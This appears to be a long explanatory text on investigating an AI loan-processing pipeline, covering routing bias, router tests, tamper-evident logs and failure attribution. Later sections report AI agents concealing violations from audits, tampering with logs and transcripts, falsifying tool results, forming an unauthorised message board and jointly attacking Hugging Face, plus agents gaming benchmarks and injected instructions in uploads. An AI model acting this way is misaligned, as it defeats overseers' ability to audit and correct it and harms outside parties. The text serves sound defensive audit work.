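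The method fails completely where a probability is zero. If the lender stopped sending a random tenth of files to the other model, the small model would never get a hard file. The log would show 10 errors in 500 easy files, and with no hard files to weight, no weighting could turn that into 16%. This situation is common because many routers always take the option with the highest score. It is also typical of refusals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people who are very easy to refuse never appear among the cases with known outcomes.

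Unrecorded reasons for routing cause a less visible failure. Suppose staff choose which 50 hard files go to the small model and pick those with the clearest handwriting, so it errs on only 5 of them. If an analyst assumes that every hard file had a 0.1 probability of going to the small model, the weighted estimate is 6% instead of 16%. In credit, Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse applicants with a court judgment for debt although the scoring model would approve them. If the judgment is not in the data, no weight based on the data can account for it. The lender should therefore record the routing probability when the router makes its choice. An analyst who estimates it afterwards must assume that the recorded features explain the routing.

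On Monedo's data, estimated weights reduced the error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 to 3.2 points, but across all measures they ranked slightly behind making no correction.

Finally, estimates are imprecise when they rely on a rarely used branch. In the example, each error on a hard file moves the estimate by one percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval around 16% runs from about 9% to 23%. If only 1% of hard files went to the small model, a single error would move the estimate by 10 points. There would also be a 22% chance that the log contained no error on a hard file, in which case the estimate would be about 1%.

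### Sending a random share down another branch

The lender can fix zero probabilities by sending a small, random share of cases down a branch they would not normally take. It must select these cases with a random number, because files an officer picks as typical are not a random sample. It should also give them their own reason code, such as "random audit", so that nobody mistakes them for router errors or leaves them out of the weighting.

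For hard files, however, the small model's 30% error rate is too high. If the lender moves 100 hard files from the large model to the small one, it should expect 30 errors instead of 6. The applicants in those files bear the extra risk, while the lender and future applicants benefit from what the lender learns. The applicants bearing the risk have not agreed to this, and most would never find out.

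When the choice is between models, the lender can avoid the problem by running both on the same file and using only the large model's answer for the decision. This takes some computing time but doesn't affect the applicant. Two hundred randomly chosen hard files would be enough to estimate a 30% error rate with a margin of roughly 6 percentage points either way.

No such solution exists for approvals, because only a real loan shows whether someone repays. Randomising is useful only for approvals, since refusing people at random reveals nothing about repayment. But a loan can harm a borrower who cannot afford it. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans went bad, roughly 530 more than if they had gone bad at the same rate as ordinary approvals. An untested rule can also harm people, because it may keep refusing those who would have repaid.

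The lender can limit the damage by lending small sums to a random share of applicants just below the threshold, whose scores give it the least reason to refuse. It would learn whether to move the threshold slightly, but nothing about applicants far below it. In bail decisions, releasing defendants at random could endanger other people, so comparing lenient and strict judges is easier to defend.

### How well language-model routers choose

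Researchers can measure misrouting directly by running every candidate model on every query, so that no outcome is missing. Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs, an AI company, did this with 26 models and 800 test queries in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. They checked where six commercial routers, in 14 settings, sent each query. They compared these routers with one that chose at random between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in proportions that made the cost equal.

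All 14 settings were less accurate than the random choice, by 1 to 10.5 percentage points, and only the smallest gap could be due to chance. The router with that gap had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had fitted it on their own training data. Part of the shortfall came from the models on offer, since many routers spread queries over models that were neither the cheapest nor the best. The team's own router did not beat the random choice either. The test queries were not loan files, but the result is a good reason to check a router against a random one before paying for it.

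The routers' choices depended little on query difficulty. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between a query's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual goal, getting the most correct answers for the money, does little to favor sending harder queries to stronger models. In the statistical model they use, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(d−θ)), where d is the query's difficulty and θ is the model's ability. For models with abilities of 2 and 0, the chances at difficulty 1 are 73% and 27%, so the stronger model adds 46 points. At difficulty 5, the chances are 4.7% and 0.7%, so it adds only 4. In their tests, sending the hardest fifth of queries to the stronger model gave accuracy 6.3 points lower than sending the next-hardest fifth.

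A router built this way may send a nearly illegible payslip to the small model because both models would probably misread it. That saves money, but the file should go to a person. The lender can find such cases in its routing records only if they include each model's predicted accuracy, which would be low for both.

Other studies describe routing collapse, in which a router sends almost everything to one model. *LLMRank* (2025) found that many methods learn to send most queries to the best model at a given cost. Lai and colleagues tested routers on RouterBench, a collection of stored answers and costs for 11 models. As the budget grew, several routers ended up sending nearly 100% of queries to GPT-4, the most expensive model. A router that knew every answer in advance and chose the cheapest adequate model would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20%.

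To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each router's scores into a model's average score and the part that varied with the query. For three types of router, they looked at queries that a cheap and an expensive model handled equally well. The full score was higher for the expensive model in 79% to 98% of cases. The average alone was higher for it in 93% to 99%, and the query-specific part in only 46% to 49%, which is close to chance. On these ties, the scores mostly reflected what the routers had learned about which model was better overall.

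Routers can also collapse toward the smallest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) tested three versions of a router on 3,000 queries, about 79% of which belonged with the smallest model. All three matched the 79.3% routing accuracy of a rule that always picks that model, and they recognised almost none of the queries that needed a larger one. Removing features made no difference, so the routers were not using them. The answers were correct 78.7% of the time, compared with 86.6% under perfect routing. A lender with mostly simple files could see similarly high routing accuracy from a router that ignores the files' contents, so it should check accuracy on difficult files separately.

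Researchers disagree about the cause. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes it to noisy training labels and trains its router on results averaged over groups of similar queries. The survey of routing and cascading describes work that attributes it to a mismatch between predicting scores and choosing among near-ties, where a tiny error changes the choice. Lai and colleagues found that random noise alone made choices unstable without favouring expensive models, which suggests that cleaner labels would not be enough. The explanations may apply to different routers. If the lender stored the scores, it could see how many of its own choices were near-ties.

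A router can also pass its test by luck. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used 19 groups of tasks from RouterBench. They built candidate routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen one on the remaining 60%. Each router had to keep its error below a ceiling and answer a minimum share of queries. The cheapest router that passed the audit broke at least one of these limits on new queries in 32% of deployments, by an average of 3.15 points. Picking the cheapest favours routers that only just pass, some of them by chance.

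Requiring candidates to beat both limits by 10 points reduced the failures to 1.8%, and a method that also allowed for statistical uncertainty reduced them to 0.7%. Both still found a router to deploy in about 86% of cases, down from 92%, but the uncertainty-based method chose routers that cost more to run. When the lender approves a new router, it should therefore store every candidate's audit results, so that an investigator can later see how many candidates it compared and how narrowly the winner passed.

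## Protecting the record against change and omission

The audit results of rejected routers are useful to an investigator only if nobody has edited or removed them. If an engineer deleted those results, the approved router would look like the only one the lender had tried, and nothing in the remaining records would look odd. The lender therefore has to protect its records from its own staff and software as well as from outsiders.

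A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries. It is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing, and truthful if its entries match what happened. In run R-48213, the model read a monthly income of 2,700 as 2,100. If an engineer later changes the stored 2,100 to 2,700, the record loses its integrity. If the log has no entry for the earlier run that crashed on the same documents, it is incomplete. If the loan officer chose the reason code "misread document" but approved the loan as a favour to a friend, the record is untruthful, even if it is unaltered and complete. Cryptography protects integrity well, but it helps less with completeness and hardly at all with truthfulness.

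### A hash chain on three entries

In a hash chain, the logging software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the content of entry i, Cᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. The prototype uses SHA-256, a common standard that produces 64-character hashes. The table shows three entries from the lender's log with invented four-character hashes.

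| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payslip received | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Extracted monthly income: 2,100 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Recommendation: decline | b94a | 20d7 |

To check the log, an auditor replays the chain by recalculating every hash from the start and comparing it with the stored one. Suppose an engineer wants to hide the misreading and changes the income in entry 2 to 2,700.

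1. The auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 5f03 instead of b94a, so the change is visible.
2. If the engineer has also replaced the stored b94a with 5f03, entry 2 passes. But entry 3 still gives b94a as its previous hash, so the link between the two is broken.
3. If the engineer has corrected that link as well, the hash of entry 3 comes out as e81b instead of 20d7.

To hide the change, the engineer would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry. The check works only if nobody can find a different text with the same hash.

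### What a replay cannot detect

| What happens to the log | Result of the replay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 only | Mismatch at entry 2 | The content no longer fits its hash |
| Someone removes entry 2 | Mismatch at entry 3 | Its previous hash is not that of entry 1 |
| Someone removes entry 3, the last one | No mismatch | Entries 1 and 2 are a valid chain |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recalculates all later hashes | No mismatch | The new chain follows the same rule |
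| The pipeline never writes an entry for an event | No mismatch | The chain links only what is in the log |
| The pipeline writes a false entry | No mismatch | A false text has a valid hash too |

A hash chain offers little protection against anyone who can write to the whole log file, because they can quickly recalculate the chain. At 15 entries per run, the lender's log grows by 150,000 entries a month, and an ordinary computer can hash that many short texts within seconds. Such a person can also cut the log back to an earlier entry and continue it with different ones.

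A hash chain on its own can't reveal every change, because a trail that someone has shortened at the end or rewritten throughout still passes a replay. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much for the chain alone when they state that auditors can replay it, and check any signatures, to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail since it was written. Their prototype's checking function takes only the log file as input, so it has no outside value to compare with the last hash. It does report how many entries it checked, so an auditor who had noted the earlier number could tell that entries were missing from the end.

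They also describe the timeline as "complete relative to the stored log". This is correct, but it means only that the file has no gaps between its entries. Events that never reached the file are still missing, and the lender can find some of them by reconciling its log with the intake count.

### Publishing the latest hash

The architecture that Ojewale and colleagues propose has further protections that their prototype lacks. One is to anchor the log by giving its latest hash to someone outside the organisation. Suppose the lender sends 20d7 to its auditor on the evening of 3 March. If an engineer rewrites entry 2 a week later and recalculates the chain, the log will have e81b at that position, which the auditor can see does not match 20d7. The auditor would detect the removal of entry 3 in the same way. Sharing the hash reveals nothing about the applicants.

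Anchoring does not protect the entries made since the last publication. With one hash a day, the lender could still rewrite the records of about 330 applications unnoticed. Hourly hashes would reduce that to about 14. The outside party must also be independent, since an auditor who agreed to replace the old hash with a new one would undo the protection.

Someone also has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log's keeper knows nobody will check a particular hash, they can change the entries it covers. The auditor can check just a sample of the hashes, as long as the keeper can't predict which ones. If the auditor checks a random 10% and someone tampers with the records behind 20 different hashes, the chance of catching at least one change is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

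A dishonest lender could keep two versions of its log and send the hash of one to its auditor and the hash of the other to the regulator. Each recipient would find a valid chain. To catch this, the recipients have to compare hashes, or the lender has to publish a single hash where everyone can see it. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers as one such place.

Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the extraction program signs its entries, a database administrator without the key can't replace the 2,100 with a 2,700 that appears to come from that program. The administrator can still delete signed entries from the end of the log, and anyone with the key can sign a false entry.

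Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. It can prevent tampering, whereas hashes only reveal it. Crosby and Wallach object that such products are secure only if they work correctly, so an auditor has to trust the supplier and whoever configured the storage. The lender can use both methods, and it should keep a second copy elsewhere because hashes cannot restore an altered entry.

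### Merkle trees

An auditor checking one entry in a hash chain against the latest published hash has to process every entry that follows it, which takes an average of 40 million hashes in a log of 80 million entries. Crosby and Wallach reduced the proof to about 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two below it.

In a log of four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d, the software hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. It then hashes g and h together to get the top hash, which the lender publishes. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the lender gives the auditor that entry, d and g. The auditor calculates c from the entry, h from c and d, and the top hash from g and h, then compares the result with the published value. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing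 an entry changes its own hash and every hash above it, including the top hash.

Proving an entry's place in a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The lender could give such a proof to an applicant without disclosing anyone else's file.

The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The logs are meant to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued. *RFC 9162*, an experimental specification of the system by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a second kind of proof, which shows that an older version of a log is the beginning of a newer one. An auditor who holds the published hashes for March and April can use this proof to confirm that nobody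 removed or rewrote a March entry in between. The proof takes four hashes for a log that has grown from three entries to seven, and at most 21 for a log of a million entries.

The same specification partly addresses omissions. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. If the log's operator later cannot prove that the certificate is in the log, the receipt is evidence that the log did not operate correctly. The lender could likewise send every applicant a signed receipt on submission. If an application then vanished before the pipeline wrote its start record, the applicant could prove that it had arrived. But receipts cover only what somebody submits, so they would not reveal that an officer had changed a figure without logging it.

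Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around the checks by showing different versions of a log to different clients. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until there are mechanisms against this.

Crosby and Wallach also developed a way to prove that a search result is complete. To use it for failed runs, the lender would mark each entry that belongs to one. The software then marks every hash in the tree that has a marked entry below it, and includes these marks when it calculates the hashes above. When an auditor asks for all failed runs, the lender can skip any branch without a mark, and the auditor can verify from the hashes that no marked entry is missing. The proof cannot reveal a failed run that the pipeline did not mark. The same method would let the lender delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it had deleted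 no others.

A tree would be fast enough for the lender. Crosby and Wallach's prototype processed 1,750 events per second on a single processor core in 2009, so it could have handled the lender's 150,000 monthly entries in about 86 seconds. But the lender may not need a tree, because its log is small enough for an auditor to replay in full, and a chain with a published hash is simpler to build. A tree becomes worthwhile if applicants or regulators want to check single entries, or if the log is much larger.

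### Separating the log from the system it records

These methods protect an entry only after it reaches the log, so they do not help if the component under investigation controls what gets logged. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about multi-agent AI systems, argues that accountability after an incident fails because "the record is produced by the suspects".

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recounts that investigators in 2026 found some AI agents trying to modify logs they could access. Records can also be damaged without any such attempt. A faulty clean-up program with permission to delete files may delete the log of its own crash. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document, and HANSARD notes that content labelled as untrusted still measurably influences agents.

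The component should therefore have no permission to change or delete log entries, and ideally none to write them. At the lender, every model call and tool call can pass through a gateway, a separate program that forwards the call and records the request and response. The gateway runs under its own account, and the log store assigns the time and position of each entry. Different people should administer the log and operate the pipeline, since an engineer with access to both could change the pipeline's behaviour and the evidence of it. The experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* also kept logging separate, recording all actions outside the isolated environment in which its agents worked.

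A gateway cannot record an action that bypasses it, so the lender has to block other routes to its tools. The lender can also compare the gateway's log with the tools' own records. If the payment system lists 5,003 loans paid out in a month and the gateway recorded 5,000 payment requests, three payments took another route. If the gateway recorded more requests than there were payments, some failed or the payment system's list is incomplete.

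Even a complete and independent log may not identify a responsible component. HANSARD describes attribution laundering, in which a harmful act is spread across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not have changed the result.

### Audits and the incentive to conceal

The prospect of an audit may change how an agent behaves. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled this in a working paper of October 2026, which Market Business News summarises in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can take an authorised or an unauthorised path, and it can spend effort making a violation harder to detect. The model predicts that more frequent audits deter some violations but lead the agent to conceal the rest better.

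A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Of 200 agents, half gain 4 points from a violation and half gain 8. The penalty for a detected violation is 20 points. An audit always detects an open violation but only one in five hidden ones, and an agent loses 3 points by hiding a violation.

| | 10% of actions audited | 40% of actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
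| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 3 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.4 | 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.6 |
| Violations | 200, all open | 100, all hidden |
| Violations that audits detect | 20 | 8 |

With more audits, the agents that would gain only 4 points from a violation stop, because they would now lose at least 4.6 points by committing one. The others continue but start hiding their violations. Violations fall by half while detected violations fall by 60%, so a manager who reads only the audit reports would overestimate the improvement.

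Gans and Holden also identify conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not learn in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the provider must be able to set strong enough penalties. In the example, if hiding evidence did not work and the penalty were 100 points, auditing 10% of actions would make the expected penalty for a violation 10 points, which is more than either group gains. But if an agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 3 points, both groups would still gain from violations, however large the penalty. A lender that uses a hosted model has little influence over the penalties in the model's training, but it can control who can access the evidence and keep its selection of audits secret.

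The working paper makes a theoretical prediction and does not measure how deployed agents behave. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), also theoretical, likewise finds that a more credible check strengthens the incentive to tamper with any evidence within reach. Experimental evidence on deterrence is mixed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the stated threat of a review deterred only one of the registered models, while a stated rule worked in all of them. If most models respond weakly to the prospect of an audit, the lender may get less deterrence than the theory predicts, and perhaps less of the added concealment.

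Gans and Holden also consider tasks that an agent cannot complete. If the agent gets credit only for completion, an unauthorised attempt may be more attractive than stopping, because the agent can lose only a reward it would not have received anyway. They discuss giving credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem. This gives the lender a reason not to judge an agent by its completion rate alone.

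### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the lender can store this text in the protected log. The log then proves that the model produced the text, but the text may leave out something that influenced the answer.

The lender can measure how often the reasoning omits an influence by adding one itself. Suppose it copies 100 loan files, inserts the line "Another lender declined this applicant" into each copy, and gets a different recommendation for 25 of them. When it reruns the original files unchanged, 5 recommendations differ by chance, so the line probably accounts for about 20 of the 25 changes. Suppose also that the reasoning includes the line in 10 of the 25 cases and omits it in the other 15. Even if all 5 chance differences are among those 15, the reasoning omitted the line in about 10 of the 20 cases where it changed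 the recommendation.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* studies a different situation, in which an agent breaks an explicit rule. The agents that cheated almost always recognised the conflict in their reasoning, and a third of them considered whether anyone would catch them. The study found the agents' own reports to be a weak safeguard, so an investigator should store the reasoning as well as the closing message. But the result doesn't show how often reasoning leaves out a subtler influence, such as the inserted line, which the model may use without treating it as a conflict.

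The reasoning may also become less informative if developers train a model to satisfy a monitoring program. The same study cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that such training can teach a model to hide its intent. If the lender fine-tunes a model, it should not reward reasoning merely for looking acceptable to the monitor.

Written reasoning can still provide leads. If the reasoning for a declined application mentions the other lender's decision, the investigator can check that decision's effect with a partial replay that omits it. The investigator has to run the same test when the reasoning doesn't mention the decision, because it may still have had an effect. The rate of omissions may differ between models and prompts, so the lender should measure it again for each new configuration version.

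## Reading the records to find systemic errors

Once its records are complete and protected, the lender can look for failures that share a cause. If a reviewer simply opened traces until something looked familiar, they would mostly find the faults they already suspected. A more reliable procedure has six steps:

1. Count the failures and divide by all runs.
2. Compare the failure rates by type of input, configuration version and route.
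3. Read a random sample of the failures by hand and sort them by cause.
4. Extend these labels to the other failures by machine, and check the machine against people.
5. Find the earliest step that made each kind of failure unavoidable.
6. Change that step, rerun the cases and see whether they still fail.

The first two steps take little work and cover every run. The later steps take more work per run, so the lender should use the early results to decide where to apply them.

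### Comparing failure rates

In the month when 600 of the lender's 10,000 runs failed, 300 of the failures were among the 1,000 applications with handwritten documents. That is a failure rate of 30%, compared with 3.3% for the other applications. If handwriting made no difference, about 60 of the failures would involve handwritten documents, and chance would rarely take that number outside 46 to 74.

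Suppose the lender ran two configuration versions side by side that month and assigned applications to them at random.

| Failed runs | C-117 | C-118 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten documents | 60 of 500 (12%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Other applications | 150 of 4,500 (3.3%) | 150 of 4,500 (3.3%) |
| All | 210 of 5,000 (4.2%) | 390 of 5,000 (7.8%) |

C-118 fails four times as often on handwritten documents and no more often on the rest, although the bottom row makes it look somewhat worse for everyone. Because the assignment was random, differences between the applicants can't plausibly explain a gap this large on handwritten documents.

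Comparisons by route need more care, because the router sends difficult files to the large model. The lender should compare routes within each type of document, or weight the runs by their routing probabilities.

The lender needs to count silent failures separately. It can estimate their number from its random sample of completed runs by counting each wrong decision as ten, then compare the weighted rates in the same way.

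### Testing many groups at once

A lender that sorts its runs by ten document types, five configuration versions and four routes has 200 groups to compare. If it tests each group at the conventional 5% level and nothing is wrong, it should expect about 10 false alarms (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99.9%. An analyst who reports only the most striking group will then present a chance result as a finding.

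The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the chance of any false alarm across all 200 groups is at most 5%. The p-value for the difference between handwritten and other applications is well below this threshold.

Smaller faults may go undetected once the lender corrects for testing many groups. If 10,000 runs are split into 200 equal groups, each group has 50 applications and would normally have three failures. A group needs at least seven failures to stand out at the 5% level, but at least 11 at the corrected level. If one group's true failure rate were 20%, the lender would have a 90% chance of noticing it without the correction and a 42% chance with it.

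The lender can recover some of that sensitivity by using two months of data. It picks the ten most suspicious groups from the first month and tests only those on the second month's runs, which raises the threshold to 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. It must not include the first month's runs in the test, because it chose the groups for having many failures in that month. With either method, the analyst has to count every comparison, including those they looked at and dropped.

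### Sorting failures by cause

To find out why the failure rate is high, a reviewer reads a random sample of 60 of the 300 failed handwritten runs. The reviewer notes in plain words what went wrong in each trace before grouping the notes. Starting with a fixed list of causes would push unfamiliar failures into familiar categories.

| What the reviewer found | Runs |
|---|---|
| A digit is legible in the applicant's photo but not in the copy the model received | 36 |
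| A very large file crashed the extraction program | 12 |
| The applicant never sent a clearer photo | 7 |
| The credit service timed out | 5 |

The first cause accounts for 60% of the sample and probably for between 49% and 71% of all 300 failures.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of systems in which several language-model agents work on one task. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in an analysis of more than 200 traces from seven frameworks, 41.77% of failures were attributed to specification, 36.94% to misalignment between agents and 21.30% to checking of the result.

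*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". The percentages alone cannot establish this, because they show where failures occurred, not whether a stronger model might have coped with the same poor specification. Testing that would require rerunning the failed tasks with a stronger model and leaving everything else unchanged.

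Categories from one kind of system may also fit another poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their information private, whereas MAST is based on agents that shared a workspace. Three MAST failure modes, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, had no counterpart among the agents that kept information private, and those agents had failure modes that MAST lacks. The lender should build its categories from its own traces and check them for gaps against a published taxonomy.

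The reviewer should read some successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and examined which failure modes distinguish failed traces from successful ones. Illegible digits would be a poor explanation for the lender's failures if they were just as common in successful handwritten runs.

### Extending the labels by machine

A language model can label the remaining 240 failures. The lender first tests it on the 60 traces the reviewer has labelled, none of which may appear as examples in the model's instructions. If the model finds 33 of the 36 lost digits and wrongly reports a lost digit in 4 of the other 24 traces, it agrees with the reviewer on 53 of the 60, or 88%.

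That figure overstates the model's skill, because a program that answered "lost digit" every time would score 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Given how often each reports a lost digit, the reviewer and the model would agree 52.3% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.523) / (1 − 0.523), or about 0.76.

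The lender can also use the test to correct the model's totals. If the model reports 148 lost digits among the 240 remaining traces, its error rates imply that 132 are real, 16 are false, and it missed another 12. The corrected total is about 144, or 180 with the reviewer's 36. This matches the 180 more handwritten failures in C-118 than in C-117, which suggests that something in C-118 is making the digits illegible.

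Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 between their human experts, which shows that people can apply the categories consistently. They then used a language model to label more traces, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 1,642 traces. The model's labels need to be compared with human labels separately, and a lender that adopts MAST needs to repeat that comparison on its own traces.

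Finding an error inside a long trace is harder than sorting a trace into a category. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande and colleagues had people mark 841 errors in 148 agent traces, then asked language models to identify each error's type and location. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Models have improved a great deal since, so the score is a poor guide to current ones, but the task is closer to what an investigator needs than assigning each trace a single label.

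A language model that reads logs can be useful well before it is accurate enough to produce statistics. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs. They found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task and agents that misused credit cards when booking flights; neither would have been visible from an accuracy score. A person can establish that such behaviour exists by confirming a few of the traces the model flags, but the lender must also know how many cases the model missed to state how common the behaviour is.

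### Finding the step that decided the outcome

In a typical lost-digit run, the failure becomes visible when a rule rejects an income that makes no sense. The wrong income first appears two steps earlier, in the extraction model's output. But the digit was lost before that, when the pipeline shrank the photo. No later step used the original photo, so the resizing is the earliest step that made the failure unavoidable.

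Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this kind of tracing. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from automatically generated systems and 58 from one hand-built system, and human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods: giving the model the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it to locate the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the exact step.

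A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs and obtains its labels differently. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's developers insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails, so they know which step caused the failure without having to infer it. But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, or may occur in different proportions.

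Researchers have also made the tests more realistic. *BLADE* (2026) removes information that would reveal where the error was inserted and withholds the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often doesn't have. *ReCast* keeps all runs of the same task on one side of the split between training and test data, so a method cannot score well by memorizing the task.

*DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and it also measures whether a method comes within one or three steps of the labelled error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a smaller benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for different perspectives, and it questions the reliability of fully automated labels.

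The cause of the lender's failures is ambiguous in the same way. The lender could prevent them by keeping the photo larger, or by sending every inconsistent income figure to an officer who can look at the original. An engineer might therefore blame the resizing, while a manager might blame the check. For each failure, it helps to record both the step where the error entered and the step where the pipeline should have caught it.

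### Confirming a cause by rerunning

A trace records the order of events, but one event can follow another without being caused by it, and this is a serious objection to everything so far. Comparing many runs helps, but C-118 shrinks photos to 1,000 pixels wide, instead of 2,000 under C-117, and also has a new prompt. Every failed run under C-118 has both changes, so the traces from those runs can't separate their effects.

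To separate the two, the lender randomly selects 100 of the 240 failed handwritten runs and reruns them in a test system that cannot send messages or pay out loans.

| What the lender changes in C-118 | Runs that fail again, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 |
| Restore the old prompt | 93 |
| Restore the old photo size | 25 |
| Restore both | 24 |

The first row is necessary because the lender selected these runs for having failed, and a few will succeed on a second attempt by luck. Compared with that row, restoring the old photo size fixes 70 runs, while restoring the old prompt makes no clear difference. The last row covers the possibility that the small photos and the new prompt were each enough to cause the failures. In that case, restoring only one of them would fix nothing, and the lender might wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

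The lender should also rerun handwritten applications that succeeded under C-118, because using larger photos to prevent lost digits takes more memory and could cause more crashes.

With such a test, the objection is much weaker for this group of failures, but it still partly applies to any individual applicant. An applicant whose run succeeds with a larger photo may have been one of the few whose rerun would have succeeded anyway, so the lender would have to repeat that run several times. The test also doesn't show why C-118 went live with this fault. To learn that, the lender needs the approval record, which shows that the handwriting test was waived.

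If a rerun is impossible, the investigator should present the cause as a hypothesis. Similarly, the survey by Wang and colleagues marks a link between a source and a claim as a "candidate" if the trace shows only that content could have flowed from one to the other. Investigators of real incidents often cannot establish more than a candidate link.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, study its records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and on about 1,300 transcripts,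 each with one agent's actions and written reasoning.

The investigators established from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could follow the agents' projects over several days. They also found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

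The investigation nearly relied on a biased sample. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

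OpenAI then provided the transcripts of all agents that a simple search could link to the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. It concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, with the rest mostly lost when the agents' computing environments reset or transcripts ended early. When an engineer hands over "the relevant traces", the lender can run the same check by drawing records at random from an independent source and counting how many appear in the selection.

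Other weaknesses in the records made the analysis slower or less certain. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated these from clock readings that happened to appear in the transcripts. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, though the worst estimate was about nine hours off. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained tool results that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

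Nobody could read all this text in six days. METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The AI readers overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

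The labels also depended heavily on their definitions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some tampering with the scoring. These results are better evidence of how machine reading works in practice than a benchmark score, and they support using machine reading to find passages for people to check.

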